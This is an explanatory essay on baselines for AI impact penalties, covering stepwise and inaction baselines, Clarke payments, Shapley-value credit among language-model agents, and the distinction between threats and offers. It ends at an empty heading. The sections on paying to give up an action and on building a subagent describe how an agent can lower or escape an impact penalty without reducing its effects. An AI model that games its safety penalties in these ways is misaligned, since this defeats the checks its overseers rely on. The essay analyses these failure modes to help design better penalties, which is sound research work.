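In a chaotic environment, small differences grow until two futures have little in common. If an agent crosses the street instead of standing still, next month's weather may differ in thousands of places. The agent's penalty for crossing the street can then be nearly as large as its penalty for doing something terrible.

Suppose an agent can do a job carefully for a reward of 5 or take a harmful shortcut for a reward of 6. In a calm world, the careful method deviates from the baseline by 0 and the shortcut by 1, so any penalty weight β above 1 makes the agent careful. Now suppose the world is chaotic, and every action except idling adds 9 to the deviation. The careful method then scores 5 − 9β, the shortcut 6 − 10β and idling 0. The careful method beats the shortcut only if β is above 1, and beats idling only if β is below 5/9, so no value of β makes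 the agent do the job carefully.

Lindner and colleagues note that the common way of setting β, starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful, can take an agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. They also think the problem gets worse as agents get better at prediction, because they can foresee more of the differences their actions will make. The problem is less severe if the environment is sensitive only to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, since the agent can do most jobs without them.

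Describing the world more coarsely helps a little. An online shop, for example, can forecast total demand without modelling each customer. But a small disturbance can still change coarse features, such as the weather in a particular city.

Lindner and colleagues suggest a more promising repair, which bases the penalty on Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of probabilities, averaged over outside disturbances. If the chance of a storm is 10% whether or not the robot goes for a walk, the walk has no measured effect on storms, even though it changes the day one arrives. In 2021 they knew of no penalty that worked this way. The method also doesn't solve the driver example, since a car that nobody steers crashes with high probability.

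### Paying to give up an action

Many deviation measures depend on what the agent could do next, so the agent can change its penalty by changing its own abilities. Armstrong gives an example in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020). A robot in a gridworld earns a reward r the first time it stands on a blue button. There is also a red button, used only to define the penalty. The penalty is an attainable utility measure with a single auxiliary reward of 1 for reaching red. With a discount factor γ, being n steps from red is worth γⁿ. Whenever the robot's distance from red changes, the penalty is the difference between the value after its move and the value after a noop.

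The robot starts 7 steps from red. One route to blue takes 8 steps, passing within 3 steps of red and ending 7 steps from it. The other takes 46 steps and goes as far as 30 steps from red. These distances fit a straight corridor with the red button three squares south of its midpoint, plus a long detour. When the penalties along each route are added up, the middle terms cancel, leaving 2(γ³ − γ⁷) for the short route and 2(γ⁷ − γ³⁰) for the long one.

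Armstrong then lets the robot bar itself, free of charge, from moving south for a number of turns. Twelve turns are enough in the corridor. The earliest the robot could reach red is then turn 15, so it pays γ⁷ − γ¹⁵ once. While it walks to blue, stepping forward and standing still leave red equally far off in time, because in either case it would have to wait for the bar to end. It pays nothing more. Suppose γ is 0.8 and r is 10:

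| Plan | Discounted reward | Total penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 1.678 | 0.605 | 1.073 |
| Long route | 0.000 | 0.417 | −0.417 |
| Bars itself, then short route | 1.678 | 0.175 | 1.503 |

The robot would give up as much as 0.43 for the restriction. People sometimes restrict themselves too, for example by locking away the biscuits, because they expect to be tempted. The robot is not tempted to press the red button, and it would walk the same route without the restriction. It accepts the loss only to change which actions are counted as available to it when the penalty is calculated.

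Counting only losses of ability doesn't remove the incentive, because the short route's penalty is then 0.302, for walking away from red, which is still more than 0.175. The starting-state and initial inaction baselines have a similar weakness. Under them, the robot is penalized at every step on which it is less than 7 steps from red, its distance if it had stayed put. These penalties total about 1.04 on the short route, so the robot would gain from any restriction that kept red 7 turns away throughout and carried only a small penalty.

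*Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* traces the inconsistency to the deviation measure rather than the stepwise reset. If a penalty depends only on the actual and baseline states, and not on the best use the agent could make of its actions, it works like an ordinary reward, and the agent gains nothing by restricting its future choices.

Even if no designer would offer a free button that removes an action, the agent can often get the same result by changing its surroundings, for instance by walking through a door that locks behind it. We can model a robot that can't go south either as having fewer actions or as being in a different state, so forbidding the agent to edit its list of actions wouldn't help much.

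The restriction may even be welcome in some cases, since an agent that gives up general abilities and keeps only those it needs for its task is arguably safer. In the gridworld, though, the robot gives up only abilities it wouldn't have used, so its penalty falls without any reduction in its effects.

### Building a subagent

An agent can also get around the penalty by building another agent to do the work. Suppose Ann hires her nephew on Monday to dig a channel from Ben's well, starting on Wednesday, and then sits at home. From Tuesday on, she does nothing. The stepwise baseline also has her doing nothing, with the nephew already hired, so the actual and baseline states are identical and she incurs no penalty while he digs. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, another of Armstrong's posts, makes this argument for every deviation measure, as long as the world involves no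 chance.

Krakovna replied that a stepwise baseline without rollouts misses any delayed effect, whether or not there is a subagent. Rollouts would compare a future in which Ann hires the nephew and then idles with one in which she only idles, and the channel appears in the first. In Armstrong's example, the rollouts miss the subagent because the auxiliary reward counts only the original agent's presses of the red button and the subagent never presses it. Krakovna suggested choosing auxiliary rewards so that any subagent would be certain to achieve at least one of them.

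Armstrong answered that a penalty for building the subagent prevents it only if that penalty is larger than the one the agent would incur by doing the job itself. On the winding road, an agent that steers incurs a penalty at every bend, while one that builds a driver incurs a single penalty for the predicted journey and then does nothing. Krakovna agreed that this is a general fault of rollouts and needs fixing. Her reply therefore only partly defends the penalty, since a designer who sets β low enough to allow useful work may also make delegation worthwhile.

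The initial inaction baseline doesn't disappear in this way, because it still describes a world in which nobody built the subagent. But a measure of the agent's own abilities can miss most of what the subagent does. In one version of the gridworld, the agent is penalized for getting too close to the red button, because it could then press it. A subagent that ignores the agent's orders can walk right past the button without changing the agent's measured ability, because the agent is still far away and can't have the button pressed any sooner. The penalty was meant to stop the agent from gaining certain powers, but it stops the subagent only from using them. If the auxiliary reward depends on teleporting, for instance, the subagent can acquire the ability to teleport without penalty as long as it never teleports.

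The measure could include the subagent's abilities, but that requires a way to recognise a subagent. A machine whose fixed program takes it past the red button is hard to distinguish from a boulder rolling past the button. Asking what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south makes little sense, and a designer may be no better able to answer that question about the machine.

Penalising losses of ability gives some protection. If the agent hands its only pair of legs to the subagent, it can't reach the red button itself, so it incurs the penalty unless the subagent will fetch the button on command. If the penalty covers gains as well as losses, the agent can avoid it only with a subagent that obeys but never finishes the job sooner than the agent could have alone. This is difficult to arrange, though perhaps not for a very capable agent.

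Another defence is to measure what happens, whoever causes it. Armstrong considers a penalty on changes in the expected values of many variables. With the initial inaction baseline, this penalty is the same whether the agent or its helper changed them. This seems the best answer to subagents, but the designer has to accept that the baseline gives the agent an incentive to undo completed work.

### Reference agents and ordinary policies

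A later method from Krakovna and colleagues rewards the agent for staying able to do other tasks afterwards. On its own, this reward would encourage interference, because an agent that might later be asked to fetch the sushi has a reason to stop anyone from eating it now.

They therefore add a reference agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. The real agent earns the reward for a future task only once both agents could have completed it from their own states. In a world without chance, a task that takes n steps from the actual state and n′ from the reference agent's state contributes γ^max(n, n′). If someone has eaten the reference agent's sushi, n′ is infinite for any task that needs the sushi. The term is then zero whatever the real agent does, so the real agent gains nothing by guarding the sushi. But if the real agent breaks a vase that the reference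 agent still has, it loses the reward for every future task that needs the vase.

In gridworld tests, the future-task reward led to interference without the baseline policy but avoided both interference and side effects with it. A simpler reward for keeping changes reversible failed whenever the task itself required an irreversible action. Chance makes it harder to compare the agent with one following the baseline policy. Both should face the same luck, so that neither gets credit or blame for a random event that affected only one. A simulator can reuse the same random numbers, but it is unclear how to do this in the real world.

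The reference agent also inherits the problem of dangerous inaction. If it doesn't steer a moving car, the car soon crashes, and the agent can't complete any future task that needs it. The real agent then gets no reward for keeping the car intact. The formula allows a better baseline policy than doing nothing, but someone has to supply that policy.

One proposal is to train a plainer, less capable policy and replace the noop with its next action. The penalty would then apply to a driver that departed from ordinary driving, but not to one that stayed in lane on a bend. This handles the motorway better than any of the inaction baselines. But the agent could copy the plain policy's flaws without penalty, and if the penalty counted gains, it would also penalize the agent for improving on them. Before relying on such a policy, a designer would need evidence that it was safe, and collecting that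 evidence is much of the work that the penalty was supposed to save.

Lindner and colleagues considered a hand-written safe policy for the same purpose, but thought it would take a lot of expert time and wouldn't always be feasible. They called safe baselines for continuous control an open problem. Overman and Bayati's experiments come close to testing the general idea, but their guarantees need a harmless baseline action. Such an action is fairly easy to find when an agent is editing software and can leave a draft unsent, but in a moving car the safe action depends on the speed and the traffic and may be different a second later.

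## Removing an agent: shares, payments and credit

Under the stepwise baseline, Ann had no reason to shut Ben's gate after opening it, because the open gate was already part of the baseline. This problem can't arise with a baseline that the agent's own choices don't affect. Economists use such a baseline for auctions and other group decisions. They compare what the other participants get with what those participants would have got if the agent had stayed away.

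### The Clarke payment

The economist Edward Clarke proposed this comparison in 1971. Each participant reports how much every possible decision is worth to her. The organiser picks the decision with the highest total of reported values, then charges each participant the loss that her presence causes the others. Let v̂ⱼ(x) be the value that participant j reports for decision x, and let x* be the decision the organiser picks. Participant i pays

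pᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ v̂ⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ v̂ⱼ(x*)

The maximum, or absence term, is the most the others could have had without i. The amount subtracted from it is what they get with i present.

Suppose Cora, Dan and Ed bid for a used tractor and all report honestly.

| Bidder | Value of the tractor | Others' total without this bidder | Others' total with this bidder | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
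| Dan | 7 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Ed | 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Cora gets the tractor, pays 7 and gains 3. She would also pay 7 if she bid 8 or 50. If she bid 6, she would lose the tractor and the gain of 3. Ed could win only by bidding more than 10, and he would then pay 10 for something worth 4 to him. If the winner had to pay her own bid instead, Cora would do better to bid slightly more than she expects Dan to bid.

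In general, a participant's value minus her payment is

vᵢ(x*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ v̂ⱼ(x*) − maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ v̂ⱼ(x)

The absence term depends only on the others' reports, so her report cannot change it. The rest of the expression is her true value for the decision plus the values the others report. Since the organiser maximises the total of the reported values, she does best by reporting her true values, whatever the others report.

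The 2010 proposal had only intuition behind its baseline. Here there is a proof, but it supports absence less than it seems to. Cora's report can't change the absence term, and any other amount that doesn't depend on her report would also keep her honest, as Theodore Groves showed in 1973. The organiser could set the term to zero and pay every bidder the others' total, but he would then pay out 20 to sell one tractor. With the absence term, he never pays a bidder, no honest bidder loses by taking part, and anyone whose bid doesn't change the result pays nothing.

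In the tractor auction, it makes no difference whether a bidder is silent, idle or absent, because the others have the same tractor to share in each case. It does matter for Ann and Ben. Suppose an organiser uses the Clarke payment to decide whether Ann idles, helps or harms. Helping has the highest total, and Ben then has 5. What Ann pays depends on what he would have had without her:

| What "without Ann" means | Ben's payoff without her | Ann's payment | Ann's final payoff |
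|---|---|---|---|
| The organiser ignores her report but can still make her help | 5 | 0 | -1 |
| She idles | 0 | -5 | 4 |
| She does not exist | 1 | -4 | 3 |

A negative payment means Ann receives money. None of these amounts depends on her report, so none gives her a reason to lie. The incentive argument therefore rules out baselines that Ann can influence, but it doesn't determine whether the baseline should be her silence, her idleness or her absence.

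The other participants can still influence the absence term. If Dan bids 9, Cora pays 2 more, and the change costs him nothing. She could also bribe him to bid low. The proof covers one participant's report at a time, so it doesn't rule out manipulation by groups that act together.

### Replacing an action instead of an agent

Engineers who train several agents on a shared task need to find out how much each agent's action contributed to the team's reward. Around 2001, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed difference rewards for this purpose. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) writes them in a form equivalent to

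Dᵢ = r(s, u) − r(s, (u₋ᵢ, cᵢ))

where s is the state, u is the list of everyone's actions, u₋ᵢ is the same list without agent i's action, and cᵢ is a default action for agent i, such as a null action. The subtracted term is the same whatever agent i does, so like any fixed baseline it leaves the ranking of the agent's actions alone. But the agent no longer gets as much credit or blame for what its teammates did.

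*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes difference rewards as the team's reward minus the reward it would have received without the agent. This is slightly different from replacing the agent's action with a default. If Ann helps, her difference reward is 4 when we replace her action with idling, which leaves her living next door and everything else as it was, but only 3 when we delete her from the world.

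Replacing an agent also works when deleting it would leave nothing to measure. If one agent plans, another solves and a third checks the answer, the team may be unable to run without the planner. With a generic plan in place of the planner's, the team still produces an answer to score.

The designer still has to choose the default action, and simulate the result separately for each agent. The method in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, known as COMA, avoids both. It trains a "critic", a network that estimates the team's expected reward Q for any combination of actions. The baseline for agent i is the average of Q over all the actions it might have taken, weighted by πᵢ(a), the probability that its current policy takes action a:

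Aᵢ = Q(s, u) − Σₐ πᵢ(a) · Q(s, (u₋ᵢ, a))

Suppose Ann is still learning, and idles half the time, helps 40% of the time and harms Ben 10% of the time. Her average total is 0.4 × 4 − 0.1 × 7 = 0.9. Measured against that average, helping scores 3.1, idling −0.9 and harming −7.9, so she learns to help more often. Once she always helps, her average is 4 and helping scores 0. That is fine for training, because she has nothing left to learn, but it would be a strange way to set her wages, because she would earn nothing for helping.

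COMA's baseline is the agent's own usual behaviour, which serves as a default even though nobody picks it. The baseline also depends on a good critic. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) points out that COMA averages over a discrete set of actions, and that the baseline is accurate if the agent has tried each action often enough in each state. An agent that sets a steering angle has infinitely many actions and can't try them all.

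COMA's baseline doesn't change what the agent learns on average. The training method adjusts the probability of each action according to its score. Subtracting the same b from every score changes the expected adjustment by b times the change in the sum of the probabilities, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves a more general version for teams of language models. A baseline whose expected value doesn't depend on the agent's own output gives the same average update as rewarding everyone equally, so it can help only by reducing noise.

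They also compare deletion with averaging in a system where a router uses agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2. The team earns 1 if the chosen answer is correct. Suppose both answers are correct. If the engineers delete agent 1, the router always uses agent 2's answer and the team still earns 1, so agent 1's contribution relative to its replacement is 0. Now suppose they keep agent 1 but average over the answers it might have given. If agent 1 is right 60% of the time and the router's probabilities stay fixed, the team would earn 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.68 on average, so agent 1's contribution relative to its own average performance is 0.32.

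Paying only the agent whose answer the router uses would give agent 1 an average of 0.8 here, all taken from agent 2. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this rule trains agents to win selection, which doesn't always improve the team's result.

In one set of experiments, teams of small language models learned to solve school mathematics problems. In a team of nine, the models learned faster from a signal based on deletion than from a shared reward, and could be trained at twice the learning rate. In a team of three, no signal was clearly better. Team size may explain the difference, since each teammate adds noise to a shared reward.

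### The Shapley value

Difference rewards measure what each agent's action added, but they needn't sum to the team's reward. The essay *Shapley values* (2019) illustrates this with two donors. Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a project that costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good. The project fails without either donor, so each can claim all 15 units, for a total of 30. The total can also be too low. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and each would have done so without the other, so neither deserves any credit by this measure.

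Lloyd Shapley's solution from 1953 starts with a characteristic function v, where v(S) is how much a group S of players can obtain by itself. Imagine that the players arrive one at a time, and each receives the amount by which the group's value rises on arrival. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

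The sum runs over all groups S that don't contain player i, n is the number of players, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With two players there are only two orders, so *Shapley-Coop* (2025), which uses the Shapley value to arrange payments between language-model agents, averages what an agent is worth alone and what it adds when it joins the other. Alice and Bob get 7.5 each, and Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus.

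Four axioms determine the formula:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v of the whole group.
- Symmetry: players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if two games are combined by adding their values, each player's share is the sum of her shares in the two games.

The dummy axiom does not follow from efficiency, symmetry and additivity, although *Shapley values* suggests that it does. Dividing the total equally among all players satisfies those three axioms but still gives a share to a player who adds nothing. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) lists efficiency, symmetry and dummy but leaves out additivity, which the usual proof that the Shapley value is unique needs.

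Whether people measure their contributions by the Shapley value or by simple absence can affect what they do. Suppose Alice and Bob could each fund a separate project worth 10 instead of sharing the one worth 15. If each maximizes the difference from being absent, they share the project, because each counts the full 15 as their own contribution. The Shapley value credits each with only half of that, 7.5, so if they maximize it instead, they fund separate projects and the total rises from 15 to 20.

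Shapley shares also depend on what counts as a single player. In another example from the essay, an Indian state vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. If the government is one player, the charity's share is 250,000. If the government consists of ten bodies, all needed for vaccination, the charity is one of eleven players needed for the extra 500,000. Its share is then about 45,000, even though it does the same work and the same number of people are vaccinated.

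Ben-Gal and Tong prove that once agents interact, no fixed number for each agent can account for the value of every possible group. Crediting Alice and Bob with 7.5 each gives the correct total of 15 for the pair, but either of them alone achieves nothing.

### What the players outside a group do

In the 2010 exchange, the sceptic said that an agent should accept any improvement, however small, if all else is equal. The proposer replied that under the Shapley value the size of an offer matters. The Shapley value might also seem to answer the separate doubt about baselines, since it weights all orders of arrival equally and singles out no act as inaction.

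That is true once someone has supplied v. But v(S) is supposed to be what a group gets by itself, and this often depends on what everyone else is doing. For Ann and Ben, v(both) is 4, and several values of v(Ben) are defensible:

| What the outsider does | v(Ann) | v(Ben) | Ann's share | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not exist | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Idles | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Is as hostile as possible | 0 | -6 | 5 | -1 |
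| Tries to end up as far ahead as possible | -1 | -6 | 4.5 | -0.5 |
| Does what is best for itself | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Ann helps in every row, and a payment from Ben makes up her share. He pays 2.5 if the baseline is her absence, 3 if it is her idleness and 6 if it is her greatest hostility. Lowering v(Ben) by one unit moves half a unit from him to her. The Shapley formula therefore still requires a choice of baseline, which is made when v is defined.

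The argument for using absence as the baseline is that it measures what a person's presence adds. But Ben can't obtain the 1 unit he would have without Ann, because she does live next door, and if they fail to agree he will have 0. Idleness describes that situation better, but only because Ann would in fact idle, and using it brings back all the difficulties of defining idleness.

The oldest of these conventions is to assume that outsiders are hostile. Von Neumann and Morgenstern set v(S) equal to what a group can guarantee for itself whatever the others do, which game theorists now call the alpha convention. In the beta version, the group chooses its strategy after it knows what the outsiders will do. The two agree for Ben because he has nothing to choose. Using a guarantee avoids having to predict the outsiders' behaviour. Hostility is also the right prediction in a contest where one side's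 loss is the other's gain. But in the third row of the table, Ann harms Ben even though doing so leaves her 1 worse off and gains her nothing. Ben gets −1 there, less than if he and Ann had left each other alone.

In the fourth row, each side maximises its own payoff minus the other's, so Ann's loss from harming Ben does count. Harming him still puts her 5 ahead of him, compared with 0 if she idles, and her share falls only from 5 to 4.5. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* objects that this convention gives everyone an incentive to invent nastier ways of hurting the others. In *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games*, every set of players chooses a joint threat as an explicit part of the game, and two axioms then determine a settlement closely related to the Shapley value.

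One can instead assume that the outsiders do whatever is best for themselves, given what the group does. This seems the most realistic convention. In Ann's case it gives the same figures as assuming she is idle, but only because of her particular payoffs. If dumping rubbish on Ben's field cost him 6 but saved her 1, she would dump it, and v(Ben) would be −6 under this convention but still 0 under the idle one.

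With more than one outsider, the modeller also has to say whether they cooperate. Suppose three firms produce the same good at no cost, and the price is 12 minus the total quantity they sell. As a cartel they earn 36. If one firm leaves, it earns 16 if the other two continue to act as one, 9 if all three compete, and 0 if the other two flood the market to ruin the one that left. Because the firms are interchangeable, the Shapley value gives each of them 12 whatever the other two would do. But a firm offered 12 will leave the cartel if it expects to earn 16 outside, and stay if it expects 9.

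Game theorists often call the version with separate outsiders the gamma convention. Others let a group's value depend on how everyone else is grouped, which is more accurate but gives up the single number v(S) that the Shapley formula needs. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* considers both united and separate outsiders, notes that either case may have many equilibria, and concludes that this approach leaves far too many choices open.

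A charity's alternatives enter v in the same way. In another example from *Shapley values*, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets, which leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000. If the Gates money would otherwise have done no good, the malaria charity's share is $1.2 million. If it would have done half as much good elsewhere, the share is $1.1 million. If it would have done just as much good elsewhere, the share is $1 million, and the charity gets no credit for attracting the Gates money. The share therefore depends on an estimate of what the Gates Foundation would otherwise have done, which the axioms do not provide.

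### Credit among language-model agents

The choice of baseline has become a practical question with teams of language models. Yang and colleagues define v(S) as the score a team gets when every agent outside S follows a fixed baseline policy, either a no-op or a frozen reference model. They propose replaying the original conversation up to the removed agent's first turn, then letting the remaining agents write new messages. Their paper is purely theoretical, but the two baseline policies could give different results, because a no-op leaves the removed agent's work undone, while a frozen model does it to an ordinary standard.

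Another choice is whether the other agents may react to the removal. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) masks a worker agent out of the record, leaves the other agents as they were, and credits the worker with the resulting drop in the team's score. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) assesses the thinker in a thinker-solver pair by having the solver answer the question again without seeing the thinker's output. The thinker gets little credit if the solver can manage alone. Reusing the solver's original answer would have preserved any influence the thinker had on it.

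*The Trace Is the State* (2026) works with single messages. Its method, C3, goes back to a point in the conversation, replaces one message and reruns everything after it. With four reruns for each alternative, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.69 with a reference, compared with 0.29 for a critic that predicts the result as COMA does. The reference came from 16 reruns, so the test assumes that rerunning gives the right answer. That is reasonable if the system can return to the same point, which is easier in a conversation than after an agent has sent an email.

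The most direct evidence on removal conventions comes from Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*. They held the teams fixed and changed only what "without this agent" meant. It could mean deleting the agent, asking a language model to imagine its absence, swapping its model for a weaker one, or giving it an optimised prompt. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.4, and the weaker model was GPT-OSS-120B.

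They then measured how evenly the Shapley value spread across the agents, on a scale where 1 means equal credit and values near 0 mean that one agent gets nearly all of it. These are the results for PlanCraft, a set of planning tasks based on the game Minecraft:

| What replaces the agent | Agents talk as equals | A coordinator directs the others |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.713 | 0.580 |
| An imagined absence | 0.808 | 0.422 |
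| The same role with another model | 0.469 | 0.929 |
| The same role with a better prompt | 0.657 | 0.811 |

In the team with a coordinator, deleting agents concentrates credit on the coordinator, because little works without it. Giving the coordinator a different model keeps the role filled, so credit spreads more evenly. In a team of equals, changing an agent's model concentrates credit more than deleting the agent does. So neither convention always favours important agents.

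Some earlier methods score a team zero if it can't run without the deleted agent. Lu and colleagues point out that this mixes up an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running. A manager who wants to save money by using a cheaper model needs the figures for replacement, because she still plans to fill the coordinator's post. The figures for deletion help someone who may remove the post altogether.

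Credit also depends on what the score measures. Lu and colleagues found that some agents in a medical team improved the team's diagnoses but lowered its ethics score. Changing the harmful roles raised the ethics score without making the diagnoses less accurate.

Imagined absence was the cheapest convention, using about a fifth as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as deletion on PlanCraft. But the judge often mispredicted what happened when the researchers actually removed the agent. It was wrong in 30% to 52% of PlanCraft cases, mostly because it predicted success for smaller teams that failed. GPT-5.4 was no more accurate than the smaller GPT-5-mini and overestimated more. Actually deleting one agent at a time was a better way to save money. It identified the key agents about as well as methods that try many combinations, at between a half and a twelfth of the cost.

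## Telling threats from offers

If Ben's baseline is what he would get with Ann at her most hostile, he pays her 6 under the Shapley value for help worth only 5 to him. He would agree to this only if he expected her to harm him otherwise. Most people would say Ann had threatened him. If she asked for 3 in return for her help, they would call it an offer.

The usual definitions compare the recipient's options with a default. Someone who receives a proposal can comply or refuse. The proposal is a threat if both options leave him worse off than the default, and an offer if at least one leaves him better off. Suppose Ann makes one of two proposals:

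- The threat: "Pay me 4 or I will harm you."
- The offer: "Pay me 3 and I will help you."

| What happens | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann threatens and Ben pays | 4 | -4 |
| Ann threatens, Ben refuses and she harms him | -1 | -6 |
| Ann makes the offer, Ben pays and she helps | 2 | 2 |
| Ann makes the offer and Ben refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Ann makes no proposal and idles | 0 | 0 |

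The definitions give the expected answers when the last row is the default. Ben has 0 by default, -4 or -6 after the threat, and 2 or 0 after the offer.

### The payoffs that remain

Adding 6 to both of Ben's payoffs from the threat makes them 2 and 0, the same as his payoffs from the offer. He still prefers to pay, because paying still leaves him 2 better off than refusing. We can also make Ann's payoffs match by adding 1 to her payoffs from the threat and multiplying the results by 0.4. This turns 4 and -1 into 2 and 0, and she still prefers that he pay.

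Someone who sees only Ben's choice therefore can't tell whether Ann has threatened him or made him an offer. That depends on what he would have had if she had made no proposal. If he would have had 0, options worth 2 and 0 amount to an offer. If we add 6 to that payoff too, he would have had 6, and the proposal is still a threat.

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, gives an example in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has, but pressing it costs her $500. She demands $1,000 for not pressing it. Compared with the outcome in which she presses the button, the payment leaves her $1,500 better off and Bob $9,000 better off, as if they were two traders dividing a gain of $10,500.

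*Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, an online post from 2010, examines the common advice never to give in to blackmail. (Writers on this subject often use "blackmail" for any extortion, whether or not it involves a secret.) A person who follows the advice has to refuse threats but still accept good trades. If he can't tell them apart, he has to count it as a gift when a neighbour refrains from blowing up his car. Once a demand has arrived, he also knows that the default did not happen, so it is unclear why he should compare anything with it. The post's hypothesis is that "blackmail" is people's name for a feeling, whose reasons they can't inspect, that they should not cooperate, rather than a simple property of the decision problem. If so, a person following the advice has to rely on intuition to recognise blackmail.

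This argument rules out any test that uses only the payoffs still available. But a full description of the problem also includes Ann's earlier choice of whether to make a demand, so there may be a real difference behind the intuition.

Armstrong draws the whole sequence in *Extortion and trade negotiations*. The extorter either leaves the default alone or makes a threat. The victim then surrenders or resists, and if he resists, the extorter carries out the threat or backs down. Armstrong calls this extortion if four conditions hold:

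- The extorter likes surrender best of all the outcomes.
- The victim is worse off surrendering than under the default.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than backing down, and worse than the default.
- Carrying it out leaves the victim worse off than the default.

Ann's demand for 4 meets all of these conditions. Armstrong adds the last one because threats are common in ordinary trade, where each side keeps threatening to walk away. Three of the conditions mention the default, and he thinks disagreement about the default is a key reason extortion is so hard to identify in real life.

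### What people expect and what morality requires

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known account in "Coercion" (1969). He distinguished threats from offers by comparing the proposed consequences with the "normal and expected course of events", a phrase that *Coercive Wage Offers* quotes. If Ann normally idles, Ben's default is 0. But if she has harmed him every year so far, his default is -6, and "pay me 4 or I will harm you" becomes an offer.

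Nozick saw the difficulty and discussed a harsher case, which Kiener reports in the encyclopedia article *Coercion*. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day he proposes to skip the next beating if and only if the slave performs a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, since nobody should beat the slave or own him. Nozick's solution was to use whichever of these two baselines the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer what morality requires, so by this test the proposal is a threat.

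*Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which a drug dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 says he will now sell it only if the addict also performs a disagreeable task. Morality presumably requires the dealer to supply no drugs at all. Here Nozick used the usual sale as the baseline and suggested that the proposal is a threat. The addict would no doubt prefer the usual sale, so the rule about preferences covers both cases.

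But the rule also counts ordinary price increases as threats. Suppose Ann has helped Ben for nothing every year and now asks for 3. Ben was expecting 5 and can now get only 2 if he pays or 0 if he refuses, so by Nozick's test she has threatened him. Harry Frankfurt raised a similar objection, which the university handout *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026) explains. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer.

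Using only the morally required course as the default would avoid this result, provided that Ann has no duty to help. But it fails for blackmail in the narrow sense. In an example from Kiener, someone threatens to report another person's crimes to the police unless that person joins a clinical trial. Reporting crimes is permissible, so refusing would leave the criminal no worse off than morality requires, yet the proposal still seems to be a threat. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" also seems to make a threat, although he may be acting properly. And anyone who wants to explain why threats are wrong can't use a default that already depends on what is wrong.

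According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer thought that several baselines are useful, and that the choice between them depends on what is at issue in a claim of coercion. This is reasonable for a court deciding whether a signature is valid. But Ben wants to know whether to pay, and he can't work that out from a judgement about Ann's conduct alone.

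### Focal points and costs

Readers of the 2010 post suggested other defaults, including a focal point, or Schelling point, which is an outcome that people expect each other to settle on without discussion. On this view, people complain of blackmail when someone threatens to leave them worse off than they would be at an existing focal point. Doing nothing is usually the focal point, because most people have no dealings with each other. But people expect a passer-by to rescue a child drowning in a pond, so one who demands $1,000 for the rescue seems to be an extortionist even though he only threatens to do nothing.

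This explains much of how people use the word, but it fails when the parties see different focal points. When firefighters strike, the city and the union may each accuse the other of endangering the public. Armstrong's main example is the Cuban missile crisis. The Americans took a Cuba without nuclear missiles as the default, while the Soviets thought that a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the Americans had done in Turkey. Negotiators also try to move the default, for instance by claiming that they may be unable to control their own army. Armstrong suggests that having some agreed default matters more than having the right one, since people can adjust once they know what it is. This may well be true, but it doesn't help parties who are still arguing about what the default should be.

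Another reader proposed that the default is whatever takes the other person the least time and money, because blowing up a car and giving away food both take time and money. An example in Armstrong's *Semi-open thread: blackmail* fits this well. A manufacturer agrees to build a car for £100 under a contract that doesn't mention the colour. Black paint costs £1 and green costs £150. The buyer much prefers black and sees no need to specify it. The contract would let the manufacturer demand another £50 for not painting the car green, but the proposed default would rightly class that demand as a threat.

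However, some companies write a complete program, spend extra effort disabling parts of it, and charge customers to remove the restrictions. Selling everyone the complete program would be cheapest, so by the least-cost test, the company threatens customers with a worse product unless they pay more. Many people resent this practice, as a reader of the 2010 post observed, but a customer who buys the restricted version at a fair price is still better off than if the company didn't exist. The test also fails when harming someone is the cheapest option. If Ann saves 1 by dumping rubbish on Ben's field, the test treats dumping as her default, so asking him for money to stop counts as an offer.

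### A victim who cannot respond

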